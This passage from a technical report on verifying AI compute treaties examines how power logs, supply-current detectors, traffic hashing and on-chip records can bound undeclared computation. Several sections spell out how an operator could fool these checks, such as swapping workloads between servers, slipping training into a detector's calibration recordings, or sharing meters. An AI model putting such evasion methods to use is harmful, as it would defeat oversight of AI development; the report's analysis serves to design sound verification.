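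The ceiling should also depend on how long the event lasts. Assuming full control of low-priority jobs, Li calculated that the Alibaba fleet could have shed 2.51 MW for one hour with 95% reliability, but only 1.95 MW for 24 hours. A contract for the same average percentage of load at any duration would have overstated these amounts by 17% and 47%, respectively.

Even an accurate baseline doesn't show why power fell. A site can draw less from the grid without doing less computing, for example by running the diesel generators that Texas allows. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that once conditions settle, the voltage and current at the grid connection can be the same whether the site has reduced its computing or moved equipment off the grid. For example, a site with 80% of its equipment on the grid at full load can produce the same readings as one with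 all its equipment connected at 80% load. A fast recorder may catch a difference in the first moments, because disconnecting equipment cuts the current more abruptly than reducing its work does. Otherwise the verifier needs a separate record of the power the computers demanded, from a source that keeps measuring when they switch to backup supply.

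## How much undeclared computation can a power log rule out?

A power log alone rules out little undeclared computation, meaning operations that the monitored hardware ran but the operator did not report. Kimpson and colleagues considered a verifier with a perfect power meter on an A100 GPU and a reliable statement of the number format the declared work used. They calculated that, in the worst case, the hidden work could exceed everything the GPU could have done in that format during the whole period. Further evidence could reduce this worst case to about 6% of the GPU's capacity, but nobody can yet collect all of that evidence.

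### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation some known hardware did and checking that declared work explains nearly all of it. If it does, no room remains for a large hidden job, and the verifier never has to work out what a hidden job might have looked like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips:

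| Method | Estimate of the total | What the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient execution | Hours in which chips were active | The hours an efficient program would need for the declared operations |
| Convert power into operations | Operations estimated from power and other readings | The declared operations, plus a capped allowance for repeated ones |
| Match physical patterns | Hours in which chips were active | The hours in which power or other readings fit a declared workload |

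The simplest approach is to assume efficient execution, because an electricity meter on each server can show when its chips were active. At its published peak, an A100 does about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ 16-bit operations an hour. Suppose the operator declares $10^{22}$ operations, and the verifier assumes that good software reaches half the peak rate. The declared work would then take about 17,800 chip-hours. If the meters record 25,000 active chip-hours, the other 7,200 could have performed another $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. But an honest operator whose software reached only 36% of the peak would produce the same figures.

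The problem is worse for inference. A GPU that answers one request at a time uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity during decode. An operator that keeps its batches small to give users quick answers would leave nearly all its chip-hours unexplained. The report suggests basing the assumed efficiency on what operators achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it. That would work for an operator with poor software, but not for one that has chosen speed over efficiency.

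No simple formula converts power into a number of operations. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and how much data the chip moves for each operation, and the chip also loses some power through idle circuits. Power readings may therefore narrow the number of operations only to a set of possibilities, such as one number if the chip was training and another if it was running inference.

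An operator can hide work when the same readings fit more than one workload. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, while those from another server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually runs 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can then produce genuine results for everything it declared while hiding another 100 units of each workload. To prevent this, the verifier could require operators to run each workload on the hardware that suits it best.

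Even a perfect count of operations might not match an honest declaration. In training, chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run that needs $10^{25}$ operations without repeats might execute $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, in an example from Scher and Thiergart. If the verifier always allows for that much repetition, an operator who repeats nothing can hide extra work equal to half the declared amount. Inference doesn't normally involve such repeats, so this method suits it better than training.

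### How much hidden work fits the meter reading

Kimpson and colleagues worked out how wrong the conversion from power to operations can be when the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. They start from the energy that one GPU uses over a period,

$$E = r_d\,C_d + r_u\,C_u + E_0 .$$

Here $C_d$ and $C_u$ are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, $r_d$ and $r_u$ are their average energies per operation, and $E_0$ is the overhead, the energy the GPU uses regardless of what it computes. The verifier wants to find $C_u$. It knows $E$ from the meter and $C_d$ from the declaration, but has only a range for each of $r_d$, $r_u$ and $E_0$.

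The most energy an honest operator could use is $r_d^{\max} C_d + E_0^{\max}$. A reading above this shows that something undeclared ran. An operator with something to hide will therefore keep the total at or below that level. It can make room by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeping the overhead low, then spend the energy it saved on hidden operations of the cheapest kind. The hidden work can then be as large as

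$$C_u \le \frac{(r_d^{\max} - r_d^{\min})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_u^{\min}},$$

where $\Delta E_0$ is the width of the range for the overhead.

To compare machines and periods, Kimpson and colleagues divide the hidden work by $C_{\max}$, the number of operations the GPU could do in the declared format if it ran at its peak rate $F_{\max}$ throughout. They call the result $\beta$. If the declared work takes up a share $h$ of that capacity, and the uncertainty in overhead power is $\Delta P_0$, the energy term is

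$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_d^{\max} - r_d^{\min}}{r_u^{\min}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_u^{\min} F_{\max}} .$$

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a share $h$ of the period, which leaves at most $1-h$ for anything else. If the hidden work uses a format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity term is

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1-h)\,\gamma .$$

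The hidden work has to satisfy both constraints, so $\beta$ is the smaller of the two terms. As $h$ increases, the energy term rises because the operator has more energy to misrepresent, and the capacity term falls because the declared work leaves less time for hidden work.

### The figures for an A100

The declared work in the main example uses 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit matrix multiplications described at the start of this report used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (pJ) per operation, depending mostly on the input values.

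For the undeclared work, Kimpson and colleagues needed to know how much energy one more operation uses on a GPU that is already on. They ran a fixed amount of declared work in ten-second periods, added different amounts of 8-bit work and measured how energy use rose with the amount added. Each added operation used about 0.53 pJ, and they took the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. This is less than the 0.786 pJ average for the least energy-intensive 8-bit work, because the average includes a share of the overhead, which an extra operation doesn't increase.

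The overhead varied with the state of the GPU, from 62.9 W for a cold card with no program loaded to 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% meter error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, an uncertainty of 41.2 W. The A100's published peaks are 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit, so $\gamma$ is 2. With these numbers,

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} + \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 312} \approx 2.14\,h + 0.26, \qquad \beta_{\text{capacity}} = 2\,(1-h).$$

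| Declared share of capacity | Energy term | Capacity term | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is 1.16, when the operator declares 42% of the GPU's capacity. The operator chooses how much to declare, so a verifier has to plan for the worst case.

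$\beta$ can exceed one because it measures hidden work against the GPU's capacity in the declared format, and the hidden work uses a faster format. At 42% utilisation, the GPU is free for 58% of the period. It runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in that free time it can do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as the 16-bit operations it could do in the whole period. Its total operations, declared and hidden, could be almost four times what the operator declared.

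The table also shows that the power log adds nothing when the declared share is above 42%, because the capacity term is then smaller, and the verifier can calculate that term from the declaration and the chip's published peak rates. For a busy GPU, the best evidence against hidden work is therefore proof that the declared work kept it busy.

Below 42%, the log rules out some hidden work, and a low reading rules out more than the table suggests, because each $\beta$ assumes the highest reading that an honest operator could produce. At a declared share of 20%, honest work could draw 128 to 238 W on average. If the meter shows 238 W, hidden work of up to 0.69 is consistent with the log. If it shows 150 W, at most 21.6 W could have gone to hidden work, which limits it to 0.14.

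Suppose a rule limits an A100 to $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. Its 16-bit capacity is about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$, and the operator declares 42% of that, or $1.1 \times 10^{19}$. With $\beta$ at 1.16, up to $3.1 \times 10^{19}$ undeclared operations would be consistent with the log, so the verifier cannot tell whether the operator complied. If the verifier could lower $\beta$ to 0.059, the total would be at most $1.3 \times 10^{19}$, which would show that the operator complied.

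The bound may overstate how much work a real operator could hide, because it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all take the values most favorable to hiding work at the same time. In matched test runs, however, undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of the GPU's capacity went undetected. The bound also uses published peak rates, and would be 0.91 at the rates Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached.

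### What extra knowledge is worth

The verifier can lower $\beta$ by learning more about the declared work, the hidden work or the overhead. Each row of the table adds a condition to those in the rows above.

| What the verifier knows | What changes | $\beta$ | Can a verifier rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, and that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic | Starting point | 1.16 | Only with a separate check of the format |
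| Energy per operation of the declared work, from re-running it | Uncertainty falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | No, because it can't observe the clock speed |
| Hidden work resembles two measured 8-bit workloads | Minimum cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | No, this is an assumption about the operator |
| The GPU had a program loaded throughout | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | Plausible if the GPU was in continuous use |

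The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own hardware to find how much energy it should have used, so the operator can no longer overstate the energy that work needs. The remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ is an assumed difference between machines. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and a difference that small would lower $\beta$ to between 0.29 and 0.32. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which might apply to another vendor's chips, would give a $\beta$ of about 0.54.

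This step works only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the clock speed, through the voltage it requires, can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work lowers $\beta$ only to about 1. Three methods could establish the clock speed, though none is ready for use: the GPU could report it in a form the operator can't forge, the site could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions.

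The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on what the operator is hiding. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also measured one layer of a real language model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, converted to 8-bit numbers, as it processed text. The layer used at least 2.53 and 3.16 pJ per operation in two configurations, so the same spare energy would power about a fifth as many hidden operations.

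They don't present 2.53 pJ as a minimum for all useful work, and their data suggest that the minimum is lower. Their plain 16-bit matrix multiplications use at most 2.19 pJ per operation, even with realistic input values, and training a language model consists largely of such multiplications. If useful hidden work could use as little as 1 pJ per operation, the formula would give a $\beta$ of about 0.18 at this step instead of 0.071.

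A milder assumption is that the hidden work also uses 16-bit arithmetic, as Kimpson and colleagues expect of an operator secretly training a frontier model. This assumption lowers $\beta$ from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. It isn't safe for hidden inference, because operators often serve models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

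After all four steps, the overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains. Replacing its estimated range with a trusted measurement at the site would lower $\beta$ further, to 0.030.

### How far the figures carry over

The figures come from a single GPU model, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The method applies to any chip, but each one would need new measurements of energy per operation and overhead. The researchers also couldn't set the clock speed on their machine. An operator who can set it will have a wider range of energies to choose from, so the true worst case may be higher than 1.16.

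The measurements also come from the A100's own energy counter. A verifier's external meter would include conversion losses, and perhaps the power used by fans, processors and cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain. If these added 50 W of uncertainty per GPU, the value of 0.34 for re-run work would rise to about 0.64.

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole facility, where many GPUs share meters and cooling and the operator decides which GPU does the declared work. Sharing a meter can make hidden work harder to rule out. Suppose one A100 is fully occupied with declared work and another is idle. If each has its own meter, the busy GPU has no time for hidden work, and the idle one could hide at most 0.26 of its capacity. If they share a meter, the operator can save energy on the busy GPU and use it on the idle one, which could then run hidden 8-bit work for the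 whole period, equal to 2.0 on the same scale, or nearly eight times as much.

### Checking that the declared work ran

These values of $\beta$ assume that the declared work ran on the monitored GPU. If the operator only pretended to run it, its time and energy become available for hidden work. In the worst case above, with 42% declared, the A100 could then spend the whole period on hidden 8-bit work, and $\beta$ would rise from 1.16 to 2. A verifier can't tell from a power log whether the declared work ran, because hidden work can draw the power that the declared work would have drawn.

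*Sable* (Kimpson et al., 2026), a proposal for proving that a language model's answers are genuine, lists several kinds of evidence. Trusted hardware could certify the computation, or other parties could re-run it or check the output for statistical traces of the declared model. The operator could also supply a cryptographic proof, which anyone can check later without seeing the model's weights. But earlier systems took up to fifteen minutes to prove a single inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper also cites an attack in which a "hollow" model, whose weights make it trivial to compute, passes such proofs with little computation.

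Re-running inference is more practical, but the verifier can't just check that the two texts match. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the software and the batch, and this slightly changes the results. These small differences can change one token, which can then change the tokens after it. *DiFR* (2025) avoids this problem by checking one token at a time. The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the same input, scores each token the operator produced, and tests whether the differences look like harmless numerical noise or like a different model, number format or sampling setting. The first row of the table requires this kind of format check.

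Re-running the declared work shows whether the answers are right, but not where the operator computed them. An operator could produce the declared answers at another site and use the monitored GPUs for something else. Re-running work is therefore most useful alongside evidence of what the GPUs were doing and what entered and left the building.

### Matching the pattern of the current

Fast variations in a GPU's power supply provide some of that evidence. Kimpson tested this form of compute accounting in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording an H200's supply current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (prefill, decode and idling). The detector flagged anything that looked different from those recordings.

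The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when the operator disguised it in one of five ways, such as running it beside inference on the same GPU. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson and colleagues have tried a different test, which looks for training's regular rhythm at a facility meter, but only in simulation.

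The detector's main weakness is its reliance on recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out a type of declared work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording, the detector may learn to accept training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level let the hardest case escape detection completely, with no unusual alarms to warn the verifier. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running known training to confirm that the detector still detects it.

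An alarm means only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. It shows which hours need an explanation, but not how many operations were hidden. The test used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this detector. The test day included less than half an hour of declared decode, so the false-alarm rate for a busy inference service could be much higher. A service that runs many models under changing load would need recordings of them all.

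### Recording what enters and leaves

Hidden computation is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every data link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device sends the verifier hashes of all the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that declared work accounts for it.

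The number of checks a verifier needs depends on how much misreporting it is willing to miss, not on the volume of traffic. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ random checks find at least one false record with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. For example, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

The device complements a power log well when the concern is hidden inference, because answers have to reach users. It is weaker against hidden training, since a trained model can stay inside the building until the operator finds another way to remove it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device restricts the removal of results rather than the computation. It also depends on guards or cameras to stop anyone from carrying out a disk or adding an unmonitored cable. An operator could also hide information in answers that the verifier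 can't reproduce exactly. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Records made on the chip

The most direct evidence would be a count of operations made by the hardware itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions counting operations with the chip's performance counters or by scanning the programs it runs, and using power as a rougher alternative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such a count trustworthy by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work. Statements from many chips could be combined to show that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations,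 without revealing the exact figure.

Nobody has built such a system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Existing chip security features don't have a reassuring history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture.

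An on-chip record of clock speed alone could still help a great deal. On Kimpson and colleagues' figures, a reliable one would let a verifier who re-runs the declared work lower $\beta$ from about 1 to 0.34. A signed clock record would reveal much less about the operator's work than a full record of the chip's activity and should be easier to secure, but someone would still have to show that the operator couldn't falsify it.

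People can also provide evidence that sensors cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews, partly because hundreds of people work on a large model. The GPT-4 paper, for example, lists 287 contributors. These methods may become less effective as AI does more of the engineering, because fewer people would need to know about a hidden project.

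### Chips outside the metered site

None of this evidence covers chips the verifier doesn't know about. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes checking whether known chips do what the operator declared from checking whether the list of chips is complete. The list may have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands to millions of the others have no known owner.

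Parshall examines whether electricity records could reveal a hidden group of 16 H100s, roughly the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, the group would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes, with little variation between day and night. Few businesses draw power this steadily. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six did. A group with its own meter would therefore stand out, but one behind the meter of a factory or a large office could go unnoticed without an inspection.

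Utilities find stolen electricity by comparing the power entering part of the grid with the total on customers' meters. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method, among others, to cut theft by more than 80%. A verifier could make the same comparison at a declared data centre, between its power supply and the sum of the meters inside it. A persistent difference that cooling and losses couldn't explain might come from a room of undeclared GPUs. Parshall leaves the details of this comparison to future work.
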